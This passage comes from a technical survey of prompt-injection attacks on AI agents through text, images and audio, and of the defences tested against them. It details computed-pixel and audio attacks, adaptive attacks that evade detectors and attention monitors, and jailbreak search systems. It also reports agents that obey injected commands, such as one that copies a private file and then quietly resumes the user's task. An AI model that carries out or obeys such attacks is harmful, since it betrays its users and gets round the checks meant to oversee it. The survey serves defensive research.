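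The same training went wrong on the other models. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also fetched the page for only 80.7% of harmless requests. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool altogether, and Qwen2.5-7B began repeating tool calls, including for 99.0% of the harmful requests. Each model had only one training run, with the same settings, so other settings might have worked better.

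## Tracing the effect of wording inside the model and by re-running the agent

Experiments on wording can show that a phrase changes how often an agent calls a tool, but not how the phrase has that effect or what caused a particular call. Testers with access to the model's internals can look for the effect in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and change those numbers to see whether the calls change too. If testers can only run the agent, they can rerun it with part of its input masked or removed and compare the calls.

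### Directions and their removal

At each layer, a model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. Suppose a tester collects these lists for many requests to plan a route through a botanical garden, and for matching requests only to describe the garden. Subtracting the second group's average list from the first's and scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction. If each list had only two numbers and the averages were (5, 6) and (2, 2), the difference would be (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the direction d would be (0.6, 0.8).

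To remove the direction from an activation x, the tester subtracts the part of x that lies along it, which is called its projection:

x′ = x − (d · x) d.

For x = (4, 2), d · x is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, so x′ is (1.6, −1.2). This removes the part of x that lies along d and leaves the part at right angles to d unchanged. If the model now calls the tool more or less often, the removed part may have influenced the call.

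But interfering with a model's activations might change its behavior regardless of which direction is removed. The tester therefore repeats the experiment with a random direction perpendicular to d and counts only the difference between the two results. This control is imperfect because an activation usually has only a small component along a random direction, so removing it may disturb the model less than removing d does.

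### Removing the operation

Nawal and colleagues estimated such a direction from their factorial experiment, comparing harmful requests that kept the original operation with versions that had a neutral one. They read the activations at the last token before the model starts to respond. To test the direction on unseen requests, they estimated it on four fifths of the tasks, removed it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every task had served as a test. These are the changes in the rate of tool calls beyond the random control, in percentage points:

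| Model | Original operation (95% interval) | Neutral operation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | +9.5 (6.5 to 12.8) | +0.3 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | +8.0 (4.9 to 11.2) | −0.7 |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | +7.0 (4.6 to 9.5) | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.0 (0.5 to 3.7) | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.7 (−1.4 to 2.7) | −0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.5 (−2.4 to 1.4) | +4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −2.6 (−5.6 to 0.7) | −1.4 |

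In four of the seven models, removing the direction made tool calls on the original requests more likely. The effects are much smaller than those Nawal and colleagues found when they chose and tested the direction on the same requests. In that test, removing it raised Granite's call rate by 50.7 percentage points and Llama-3.2-3B's by 24.8.

The direction is not specific to harmful operations. With Mistral-7B, removing it changed calling only on the neutral requests. The four models at the top of the table hardly changed on neutral requests, but they already called the tool on at least 95.9% of them, so the rate could not rise much. In a further check on the full data, limited to requests that had not led to a call, removal had a clear effect in five models and none in Qwen2.5-7B or Mistral-7B. Two of the five had too few such neutral requests for a comparison. In the other three, the effect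 was not limited to the original operations, so the direction seems to influence calling more generally in those models.

Nawal and colleagues also estimated a direction that separates written refusals from compliant answers, and pushed the activations along it. Compared with pushing along a random direction, this lowered the call rate by 71.4 points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 33.3 in Hermes-3 and 5.8 in Llama-3.1-8B, but raised it by 11.9 in Qwen2.5-7B. The other three models gave no usable comparison. Refusing in words and withholding a call are therefore linked inside some models, but pushing along the refusal direction does not always reduce calls.

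### Readable information and information that drives action

A tester can also read activations without changing them. Nawal and colleagues trained classifiers to flag harmful calls before they ran. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a classifier that read activations caught at least 98.7% of the harmful calls in each of six models. A classifier that read only the text of the request caught at least 98.4%, so the activations added almost nothing.

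A model may not act on information that a tester can read from its activations. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in *Readable Before Actionable*, using the distinction between instructions and data. "Calculate 24 plus 76" is an instruction after "Execute this request" but data after "Summarize this note". They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B to tell the two apart. It ranked a random instruction above a random piece of data 92.4% of the time, even when the link between quotation marks and the text's role was reversed after training. A classifier that saw only features such as length and punctuation did no better than guessing.

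To find where activations drive the choice of tool, they paired requests such as "Show me the weather in Reykjavik now" and "Could you compute 24 plus 76?". They used a technique called activation patching to copy the activation at the last token of the weather run into the calculator run. Patching never changed the choice at the layers they tested up to layer 16 of 28. At layer 18, it made the model choose the weather tool in all 100 pairs.

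They then copied only the part of the activation along the direction that separates instructions from data. This changed the choice in 82% to 98% of pairs at layers 18 to 22 but in none at layers 8 to 16, although the probe could already detect the role before layer 18. Copying the rest of the activation changed the choice in at most 7% of pairs.

The result is a little odd because both requests in each pair are real instructions. The two requests need different tools, so the direction must carry information about tools as well as roles. Yu and colleagues accept that the test shows only that the choice is sensitive to this direction.

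### Editing activations as a defence

Yu and colleagues also used directions to defend agents. They reduced an activation's component along the direction whenever that component exceeded its average on harmless prompts. In a test with six tools, the tool results contained an attacker's argument, such as an email address. With the edit, the model put this argument in its call in 12.4% of runs, down from 88.2%. On clean results, the share of correct arguments fell slightly, from 92.5% to 91.2%.

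On AgentDojo, they estimated the direction from runs in which the agent had followed or resisted an injection. They then applied the same edit at different places in 96 trajectories per model:

| Where they edited | Attack success, Qwen-2.5-7B | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Last token before the action | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| The injected text | 28.1% | 30.2% |
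| A random token | 83.3% | 82.3% |

The result of editing a random token shows that the location of the edit mattered. In both models the probe was most accurate at the last token before the action, but editing the injected text stopped slightly more attacks than editing that token, a difference of only three trajectories.

The defence was weaker in a larger test of 240 Slack trajectories, where it lowered attack success from 34.6% to 21.2%. The direction that separates instructions from data left attack success at 33.8%, no better than a random direction, so it was a good signal for the probe but did not work as a defence there. Directions also transferred poorly between sources. One estimated on tool results had little effect on attacks through the agent's stored memory. An adaptive attack on Llama succeeded 26.3% of the time without the edit and 27.4% with it.

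### Running the agent again without the user's request

Most developers who build on commercial models cannot see activations, but they can run the agent twice. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reason that a hijacked agent's next tool call depends mainly on the injected text, so the agent should make the same call even without the user's request.

Suppose the picnic invitation arrives by email, with the line about lemonade, and the user asks the agent to read it and add the forecast to her calendar. The agent proposes one call that adds the forecast and another that adds "bring lemonade". MELON then reruns the agent with the same email and weather result, but replaces her request with a neutral task, which is to summarise the text and follow any instructions in it. If the agent proposes the lemonade call in this masked run too, the call did not depend on her request, and MELON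 stops the agent. The forecast call should not appear in the masked run, because the email contains no instruction to add the forecast.

The two runs may reach the same call at different times, since the original agent may finish the user's task first. MELON therefore stores every call from the masked run and compares the original run's later calls with all of them. It ignores the accompanying text, which can differ even when the calls match. With GPT-4o and AgentDojo's strongest attack, MELON cut attack success from 51.0% to 0.95%. When Zhu and colleagues compared the text as well, attack success was 17.3%.

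MELON ends the whole run when it detects an attack, and the share of user tasks completed under this attack fell from 54.1% to 32.9%. It also raised false alarms on 9.28% of harmless tasks. In all of these, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues consider such requests real security risks, even though the agent was doing what the user asked.

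### Weakening or removing what the agent read

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the user's request and weakens the tool results. A language model rewrites commands as reports, so "You should add 'bring lemonade'" becomes "The text states that 'bring lemonade' should be added". It also turns structured data into plain sentences and tones down claims that an action is necessary. The agent should then stop making the lemonade call but still make the forecast call, because the user asked for the forecast.

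At every step, AttriGuard gives the second run the original run's past actions and asks only for the next call. Otherwise, harmless differences in planning would accumulate until the two runs were no longer comparable. AttriGuard allows a call if the second run proposes the same tool with the same arguments. If only the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the call still fits the user's task. In He and colleagues' tests, none of the fixed attacks succeeded, but the defense used about twice the usual number of tokens. An adaptive attack succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

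Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove one passage at a time and measure how much less likely the proposed call becomes:

influence of X = log P(call | full input) − log P(call | input without X).

Suppose the lemonade call has a probability of 60% with the full input, 50% without the user's request and 1% without the email. The request then scores ln(0.60/0.50) = 0.18 and the email scores ln(0.60/0.01) = 4.09. Because the email scores higher than the request, CausalArmor cleans the email and lets the agent decide again. Providers of commercial models often don't release these probabilities, so CausalArmor computes them with a smaller open model. The scores therefore measure what influences that model rather than the agent.

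### Chance, interacting passages and unnatural inputs

A single re-run can mislead because the agent's choices vary by chance. If an agent makes a call in 70% of runs whether or not it has read a passage, one run with the passage and one without will still disagree 42% of the time. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, therefore re-runs the agent many times and reports a confidence interval. When the tester changes an early step, every later step is resampled too, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which resampling still clearly changes the outcome.

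The environment can vary too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored saved states of a simulated environment and continued with a fixed sequence of actions, without any model. When tools failed at random 5% of the time, the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 states. At a 20% failure rate, they differed in 20 of the 24. The saved states omitted the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it too removed every difference. Comparing the restored copies only with one another would not have revealed the problem, because they always agreed, so a tester also needs to compare an unedited re-run with the original.

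Removing passages one at a time gives misleading results when the passages interact. If one email says to follow the host's note and the note says "bring lemonade", removing either stops the tool call, so each seems fully responsible. If two emails both say "bring lemonade", removing either changes nothing, so neither seems responsible. Shah uses Shapley values for interacting steps, averaging what each step adds over every order of adding them. In both email examples, each passage adds everything in one order and nothing in the other, so each gets half the credit. The number of combinations doubles with each extra passage, so in practice the tester has to sample them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could weaken CausalArmor's signal by spreading influence over several passages.

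Cutting the input can also create a situation that the agent would not normally meet. Zhu and colleagues found that when they deleted the user's request, the model could treat the remaining tool results as examples to imitate and make arbitrary calls, so MELON substitutes a neutral task. The agent's history can also stop matching its environment, as when a tester deletes a mistaken calendar change from the history but leaves it in the calendar. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restarting from before the mistake, or changing the history and the environment together. Editing activations carries a similar risk. Yu and colleagues cite earlier findings that such edits can activate pathways the model does not normally use.

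### Influence is not permission

Even a correct attribution does not show whether the user allowed the call. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice but leaves out the account number. The agent has to look it up, so the tool result influences a transfer that the user wanted.

They built 24 such cases and scored them with their own reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure. Moving the needed detail from the request to a tool result made the score look more like that of an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. With Llama as the scorer, this harmless move shifted the score by 1.18 on average, and replacing the permitted action with a forbidden one shifted it by a further 0.53. A threshold that avoided every false alarm missed 75% of the forbidden actions.

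In the same cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of permitted calls and 36.3% of forbidden ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It did better when Ahad and colleagues let the agent continue after a block. On 14 ordinary tasks with conflicting text in the tool results, the forbidden outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. In 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard blocked a forbidden call, the agent still did what the user had asked. In all nine runs where it blocked a permitted call, the agent did not.

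## Attacks carried by images and sound

A picture or a recording can carry an attack in ways that ordinary text cannot. It can contain written or spoken instructions, imitate part of a computer's own interface, or include changes too slight for a person to notice that push the model towards a particular output. What the attacker needs depends on the method:

| Method | In the picnic example | What the attacker needs |
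|---|---|---|
| Readable instructions | The invitation has "bring lemonade" in small type | A place to put words that the agent will see or hear |
| Misleading interface elements | A web page shows a false calendar notice, and its button adds lemonade | Control of part of a page, but no access to the model |
| Computed signal changes | Slightly altered colours in the invitation's border make the model write "bring lemonade" | Usually the weights of the model or of a close relative |

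*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) mentions attacks whose instructions appear only after software shrinks an image. The model reads these instructions as ordinary words, but the attacker has to know how the agent's software resizes images.

VWA-adv, which C. H. Wu and colleagues released in 2024, was an early test of computed changes against web agents. The attacker altered an image on a page the agent visited. AgentVigil's tests did not include such images. Later benchmarks cover all three methods, and many also test false alerts and pop-ups, which are much easier to make.

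### False alerts and written orders

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMA-SafetyBench*, tested readable instructions and false interface elements on nine models. They took honest tasks from existing datasets, chose a point in each run where a distraction could change the agent's next step, and altered what the agent saw there. Every model faced the same 1,083 cases:

| Setting | Cases | What the attacker adds | Average success rate |
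|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 200 | False pop-ups and altered forms | 43.0% |
| Documents | 200 | False stamps and notes on receipts and résumés | 48.9% |
| Phones | 283 | Warnings and permission requests | 51.2% |
| Desktops | 209 | System dialogs | 63.7% |
| Video | 191 | An alert in the last frame the agent retrieves | 69.2% |

The average over all models and settings is 55.2%. The abstract gives only the highest single rate, 87.96%, which GLM-4.6V reached on video.

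On websites, phones and desktops, an attack counted as successful if the agent chose a point inside the attacker's button. Nobody checked whether a click there would have done anything, so these rates measure only the agent's decisions. The cases also have limited variety, because the 209 desktop cases share 42 benign tasks and the video cases use 13 videos.

The testers' instructions caused part of the problem. Their system prompt for phone tasks, for example, told the agent to handle urgent dialogs immediately without asking the user. Cui and colleagues then tried prompts that left out such orders and told the agent not to prioritize on-screen alerts over the user's request. The average rate fell only to 50.6%, and for Llama-3.2-11B on desktops the rate rose from 14.4% to 35.9%. When they instead kept the original prompts and added a rule to refuse malicious or illegal activity, the average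 fell to 19.5%, though GLM-4.6V still chose the attacker's button in 46.9% of desktop cases.

An agent that falls for an attack but clicks in the wrong place can appear to have resisted it. In one desktop case, the agent wrote that it would press the fake "authorize" button but gave coordinates outside it. Cui and colleagues therefore report a second rate that also counts runs in which the agent adopted the attacker's goal but missed the target, or abandoned its original task. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet on desktops, the rate is 42.6% without these runs and 79.0% with them. The second rate combines very different outcomes, because an agent that stops work when it sees an alarming message has done less for the attacker than one that tries to press the button.

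### Pop-ups that hide where the button leads

In many of the false alerts in MMA-SafetyBench, the attacker's goal is explicit. Zhang and colleagues instead used ordinary requests for the agent to sign in, prove that it is human or allow notifications. Clicking the button downloads a file or opens a page that the attacker controls. The button's link address is in the page's code but not in the screenshot, so a defence that uses only the screenshot has little evidence of the attack.

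Combining six notices, three harmful outcomes and ten websites gives 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent. A computer-use agent receives only a screenshot and chooses coordinates to click. A browser-use agent also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. Both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

The benchmark measures how far each attack gets: diversion (the agent reaches the attacker's page), engagement (it tries to interact with the page) or compromise (it completes the harmful step, such as typing into a fake sign-in form). With no defence, the compromise rate was 89.3% for the browser-use agent and 92.0% for the computer-use agent.

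Zhang and colleagues then gave the attacker a description of each defence and up to ten tries per page. After each failure, a language model read the defence's feedback and changed the notice's wording or the page's appearance. It never saw the defence's weights. The researchers ran each chosen page three more times to get these rates of compromise:

| Defence | Browser-use, fixed page | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed page | Computer-use, adaptive |
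|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, which checks the screenshot | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Examples of careful reasoning in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Average of all defences tested | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

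Most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages, so adapting the attack could add little. Adapting it made a large difference against SnapGuard, whose apparent strength was partly accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on image complexity, and plain borders around the browser screenshots triggered that check. Several defences did stop almost all of an older set of pop-ups that stated the malicious request openly.

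Stricter detection also interrupted harmless tasks. DeAction raised an alarm in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser-use agent, but only five of 60 with the computer-use agent. After Zhang and colleagues trained WARD-2B further on their own attack pages, it stopped every attack from the fixed pages. But it raised alarms on 76.7% of harmless pop-ups for the browser-use agent and 38.9% for the computer-use agent, up from 1.1% for both.

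The design of the pages may have raised the rates. Each pop-up had only one button and appeared over a picture of a website rather than a working site, so the agent had few other ways to continue. On the sign-in page, typing any text counted as compromise, even if it wasn't a real password.

Pages that had worked on Qwen3-VL-8B also compromised agents running on Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, without any further search. They succeeded in 84% to 95% of runs on average, depending on the model and the kind of agent.

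### Pixels computed against a model

For a computed attack, the attacker first picks the text that the model should produce, then works out for every pixel whether making it slightly lighter or darker would make that text more likely. The model's gradients give the answer for all pixels at once, which is why this method normally requires the weights. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, write the search as

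minimise over δ: E[L(m(i ⊕ δ), s*)], with no pixel changed by more than ε.

Here, i is a screenshot, δ is the change to one region of it, m is the model, and s* is the chosen text. L is a penalty that grows as the model becomes less likely to write s*, and E averages this penalty over many screenshots.

Tiny changes to many pixels can have a large effect because they all push the model's output in the same direction. Suppose a very simple model decides on a tool call by adding up 100,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total increases it by 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the total would typically move by only about 0.003. Real models are far more complicated, but random patches also failed to reliably produce the chosen text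 in AgentHijack's tests.

*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to what an advertiser controls, a picture in one small area of an otherwise trustworthy page. The attack uses a search to steer the picture and an image generator to keep it looking natural. It also makes small changes to the darkest parts, where people are least likely to notice them.

They tested it on 163 recorded web tasks. The main agent, SeeAct, first describes its next action in words and then selects the matching button or menu. The last column shows how often the agent selected the attacker's target when the same area simply contained the request as readable text:

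| Model | Computed picture: action described | Computed picture: target selected | Readable text: target selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.7% | 90.4% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 70.2% | 8.6% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 98.3% | 97.2% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.1% | 95.6% | 16.0% |

The picture loses nearly all of this advantage on a different model. When Dai and colleagues moved the pictures between models, the agent selected the attacker's target in 8.4% to 14.6% of cases, with an average of 10.5%. Plain readable text averaged 8.9% on the same six models, and on GPT-5.4 it did better than the computed picture (13.5% against 8.4%). Making one picture took about an hour, so an attacker without the target model's weights would gain very little by doing so.

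The pop-ups, by contrast, worked on other models most of the time. The two tests used different tasks and agents, so the rates are not directly comparable. A plausible reason for the gap is that a pop-up works through its meaning, which other models interpret in much the same way, while a computed picture exploits numerical details of one model.

The pictures also work less well when the agent uses a different screen resolution, according to Dai and colleagues, who suggest computing them over several resolutions at once. To test whether people would notice the pictures, the study asked 30 participants to look at pairs of screenshots and say which one was malicious. They picked the MIRAGE screenshot in 22 of 300 comparisons. However, the other screenshot always came from a more conspicuous attack, so the study shows only that MIRAGE is the less obvious of the two.

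### From the model's output to a changed file

MIRAGE's main tests stop once the agent has selected an action. Liu and colleagues followed their attack through to its effect on the computer. A user asks for something harmless, such as a work log, and the agent visits a web page that contains an altered image. The attacker wants the agent to open a terminal (a window for typing commands) and copy a private file, change a setting or stop a service. The researchers tested 15 such goals with two kinds of page, four harmless tasks and five agents, running each of the 600 combinations once. They controlled all the pages and used isolated machines.

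They report three rates:

| Measure | What counts as a success | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-ASR, target text | The model's output contains the attacker's full command | 507 | 84.5% |
| TAPR, parsed action | The software that turns output into actions recognises the attacker's action | 282 | 47.0% |
| E2E-ASR, consequence | A check of the machine finds the intended change | 122 | 20.3% |

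The second measure excludes 225 cases that the first includes. Some models surrounded the command with explanations or produced broken fragments of it, which the parser could not use. Others clicked somewhere on the page instead. In some of these cases, the command had appeared in earlier tests on saved screenshots but not when the agent visited the live page, where the browser's rendering, cropping and compression alter the pixels.

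In another 160 cases, the agent's action was parsed but the intended consequence did not follow, because the agent typed into the wrong window, carried out steps in the wrong order or lacked permission for the command. These failures prevented harm, but the agent had already tried to do what the attacker wanted.

The size of the losses varies a great deal between agents:

| Model | Target text | Parsed action | Consequence |
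|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

The attack never changed anything on UI-TARS's machine, although UI-TARS looks the most vulnerable of the five if the tester reads only the model's output. It often clicked in the wrong place or repeated actions, so the lack of real consequences probably reflects poor execution more than safe behavior. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 real consequences. Without it, the overall rate would be 11.5%.

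The set-up favoured the attacker in two ways. Liu and colleagues computed each image using the same model they then attacked, and all the benign tasks required a terminal, so the agent would have opened one, the first step of the attack, anyway. An agent that was only comparing prices might have been harder to steer into opening a terminal.

The attack also depended on the image's position on the screen. In a separate check, the model produced the attacker's command in 11 of 12 trials when the image was where the search had placed it, but in none of 96 trials when the image was moved to eight nearby positions. An attacker would therefore need to know the layout of the agent's screen fairly precisely, or compute an image that still works when moved.

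When the attack did work, the user might not have noticed. In one run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the file for the attacker and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for.

### Searching across words and pictures

Each attack above uses one method that the researchers chose in advance. Two systems from 2026 search over many methods, but they target visual question-answering models rather than agents. In both, the attacker is the user, who sends a picture and text together as a jailbreak.

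In *ARMs*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 17 attack strategies, including rendering text as an image, hiding a request in a picture of an email thread, and spreading a request over several turns. The model chooses a strategy, applies it, reads a judge's score and tries again, often combining several strategies. It can take up to 30 turns on each request.

Like *T-MAP*, ARMs stores its best attacks in a grid of risk categories and attack strategies. To avoid repeating itself, the search sometimes ignores this memory. For the i-th request, it does so with probability

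εᵢ = 0.1 + 0.9e^−(i − 1).

The chance that the search doesn't use its memory is 100% for the first request, 43% for the second, 22% for the third and about 12% for the fifth, so it relies mostly on memory after a few requests. When it uses its memory, it retrieves the three stored attacks most similar to the current request.

On one set of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ARMs scored 95.2% with three retrieved attacks, 89.4% with none and 85.6% with seven. JailFuzzer also did worse with too many examples than with no memory. Trying every strategy on every request and keeping the best result scored 84.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that ARMs does more than pick the right strategy. However, some of its lead may come from having more turns.

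Li, Li and Shao (2026), in *TreeTeaming*, let the collection of strategies grow during the search. A language model starts from a single example and writes three to six strategies, grouped by theme. Other tools turn each strategy into pictures and text and try it on 50 harmful questions. In every later round, the search either improves one strategy or adds a new one. It improves the most successful strategy whose success rate is above

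τ = max{0.4 × (1 − N/15), 0.1},

where N is the number of strategies so far, provided that it has improved that strategy fewer than twice. If no strategy qualifies, it writes a new one. A strategy that works on 30% of the questions falls short when there are three strategies (τ = 0.32) but qualifies when there are six (τ = 0.24). The search therefore explores at first and later settles for improving what it has.

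TreeTeaming's attack success rate averaged 89.5% over 12 models, ranging from nearly 100% on some older open models to 61.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its main advantage is that it adapts to the target. MML, a fixed attack, did better on GPT-4o (97.8% against 87.6%) but never worked on two weaker models.

Both systems score only the model's written reply and don't check whether it made a tool call, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often the same searches would produce unsafe actions. ARMs uses GPT-4o as its main judge, and Li and colleagues use Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe text. The measured rates of harmful replies also depend heavily on the judge. When Chen and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o3-mini in one test, ARMs' success rate rose from 76.9% to 100%.

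### How sound enters a model

When a voice assistant transcribes speech before passing it to the model, an attack on the model has to survive transcription, and anyone can read it in the transcript. Newer systems pass the audio directly to the model. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of passing audio directly.

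With discrete tokens, an encoder turns each short slice of sound into a list of numbers and replaces that list with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. Suppose the codebook has only two entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A slice encoded as (0.9, 0.2) is closer to the first, so the model receives token 1. A slightly different slice, encoded as (0.8, 0.3), also becomes token 1.

Models that use continuous features don't need a codebook. A small network converts the numbers directly into the same form the model uses for pieces of text, which preserves the fine differences between slices. Hybrid systems use both tokens and continuous features.

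The codebook makes the attack harder to compute, because a small change in the sound usually leaves the token the same, so the gradient doesn't show which change would help. Chen and colleagues got round this by using a smooth approximation of the token choice while computing the attack. Their method, AudioHijack, worked well on two of the three token-based models they tested, but on the third, SpeechGPT, it caused the intended behaviour only 15% to 42% of the time. They attribute this to SpeechGPT's small codebook, which has 1,000 entries, compared with more than 16,300 in each of the other two.

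### Recordings that make a model call tools

In AudioHijack, the attacker is a third party who alters a recording, such as a song or a meeting. The user later gives the recording to an assistant with a request, such as to summarize it, that the attacker does not know in advance.

The altered sound makes the model begin its reply with words the attacker chose. If the picnic invitation came with a song, the agent might start by writing that it will add lemonade to the calendar, although nobody mentions lemonade in the song. The model then continues from those words as if the user had asked for this, and may make the tool call.

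Chen and colleagues computed each recording using 100 different user requests, so that it would also work on requests the attacker could not predict. They also designed the search to favour changes that draw the model's attention to the recording and away from the user's request. On one model, Voxtral-Mini, recordings computed for a single request succeeded on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the behaviour and on whether the search steered attention. Recordings computed for many requests succeeded on more than 77% of new requests.

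Simple noise would be easy to hear, so the search shapes the changes to resemble the echo of a room. The claim that listeners would not notice the changes rests on numerical measures of sound quality, and the study involved no human listeners. The measures compare each altered recording with a copy of the original that has a natural echo added, so someone who knew the original might still notice the echo.

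The tests covered 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour:

- **Deafness:** the model says that it cannot hear the recording.
- **Refusal:** it turns down a harmless request.
- **Disinformation:** it states something false.
- **Phishing:** it gives the user a malicious link.
- **Persona change:** it takes on a different character.
- **Tool misuse:** it makes a tool call that the user did not ask for.

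For the first five, average success on new requests was between 84% and 94%. Chen and colleagues could test tool misuse on only three of the models, because the other ten do not support tools. They gave these models a web search, a file downloader, a calendar and a mail program. The abstract's range of 79% to 96% matches the averages for the tool tasks. The lowest average is for a two-call task in which the agent had to list the user's calendar events and then mail them to the attacker.

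A tool attack counted as successful only if the model made the call, wrote it in the correct format and supplied the right arguments. For Voxtral-Mini on the calendar task, these steps succeeded 63%, 97% and 96% of the time, which multiply to 59%. The first step failed most often because the model would often ask the user for confirmation before sending the mail.

Chen and colleagues then sent recordings to three commercial voice agents. For each kind of misbehaviour, they used 50 that had already worked on a model running on their own machines:

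| Commercial agent | Model used to compute the recordings | Tool misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, Phi-4-multimodal-instruct | Phi-4-Multimodal | 58% |
| Mistral AI, Voxtral-Mini-latest | Voxtral-Mini | 65% |
| Mistral AI, Voxtral-Small-latest | Voxtral-Mini | 41% |

These rates are for recordings chosen because they had already succeeded, so a new recording would probably do worse. Anyone can also download models closely related to the first two agents, which gave the attacker nearly the same model to practise on. Voxtral-Small has a different language model from Voxtral-Mini but uses the same audio encoder. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings still transfer poorly between model families, so the results are weak evidence about voice assistants whose developers publish no related model. The study did not include phones or smart speakers. The researchers reported the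 weaknesses to Microsoft and Mistral AI.

### Defences against altered recordings

Warning the model in its prompt, with examples of injected and harmless recordings, made little difference for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check its own reply caught 28% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 4% of clean recordings. This check was least useful against attacks that made the model refuse or say it could not hear the recording, since a reply that says the recording cannot be heard does not look like obedience to an attacker.

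Other defences tried to detect altered recordings by hiding or distorting part of the audio and checking how the model responded. Hiding some of the audio tokens worked moderately well, with an equal error rate (the point where the false-alarm and missed-attack rates match) of 21% to 36%, depending on how much was hidden. Filtering or resampling the sound did little better than guessing.

The most accurate detector measured how much of the model's attention went to the recording compared with the user's request. It caught 93% of the attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. Chen and colleagues then made new recordings that drew less of the model's attention. The detector caught only 69% of those, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. Measuring attention also requires access to the model's internals, which many developers do not have.

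## What a collection of successful attacks shows, and how it is used to harden agents

An automated search can find thousands of successful attacks. Developers use such collections to harden an agent by retraining its model until it ignores the attacks. The benefit depends on how many different weaknesses the attacks exploit, and the size of the collection is a poor measure of that.

### One weakness in many wordings

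Suppose a search finds 1,000 versions of the picnic invitation that get "bring lemonade" into the calendar. In 990 of them, the planted text says that the user's task is already finished. In the other ten, it presents the lemonade as an item on a to-do list. The 1,000 successes use only two techniques, and if a model is retrained on them, only 1% of the examples will show the second.

Comparing the wording of two invitations would not show whether they use the same technique. They can share a technique but hardly any words, or look alike because both mention lemonade and the calendar even though their techniques differ. Counting distinct sequences of tool calls, as *T-MAP* does, can also mislead, because one technique can lead to many different calls.

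As Tava found with chat models, attackers trained by reinforcement learning are prone to this kind of repetition. *PISmith* (2026) and an earlier method, RL-Hammer, each train a language model to write injections. The model writes a group of injections for one goal, and each gets a reward r of 1 if it works on the agent and 0 if it fails. Training then makes an injection more or less likely according to

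A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If one injection in a group of four works, its advantage A is 1.73 and the other three each get −0.58. The formula doesn't account for novelty, so the model can earn full rewards by repeating the first technique that works.

RL-Hammer and PISmith both reward variety, but in the text of the injection. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL-Hammer earned this reward by changing capital letters, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text, while keeping the same attack technique. PISmith rewards unpredictable word choice but reduces this reward once enough attacks succeed.

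### More successes, less protection

He and colleagues tested whether a larger collection of attacks makes better training material. They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo. Against an agent running on Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. With Llama-3.1-8B, the success rates were closer, at 27.32% for PISmith and 25.18% for RL-Hammer.

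They then retrained each model on each collection in two ways. In imitation training, the model learns to take the actions it would have taken without the injection. In reinforcement learning, it chooses its own actions and earns a reward only if it completes the user's task without completing the attacker's.

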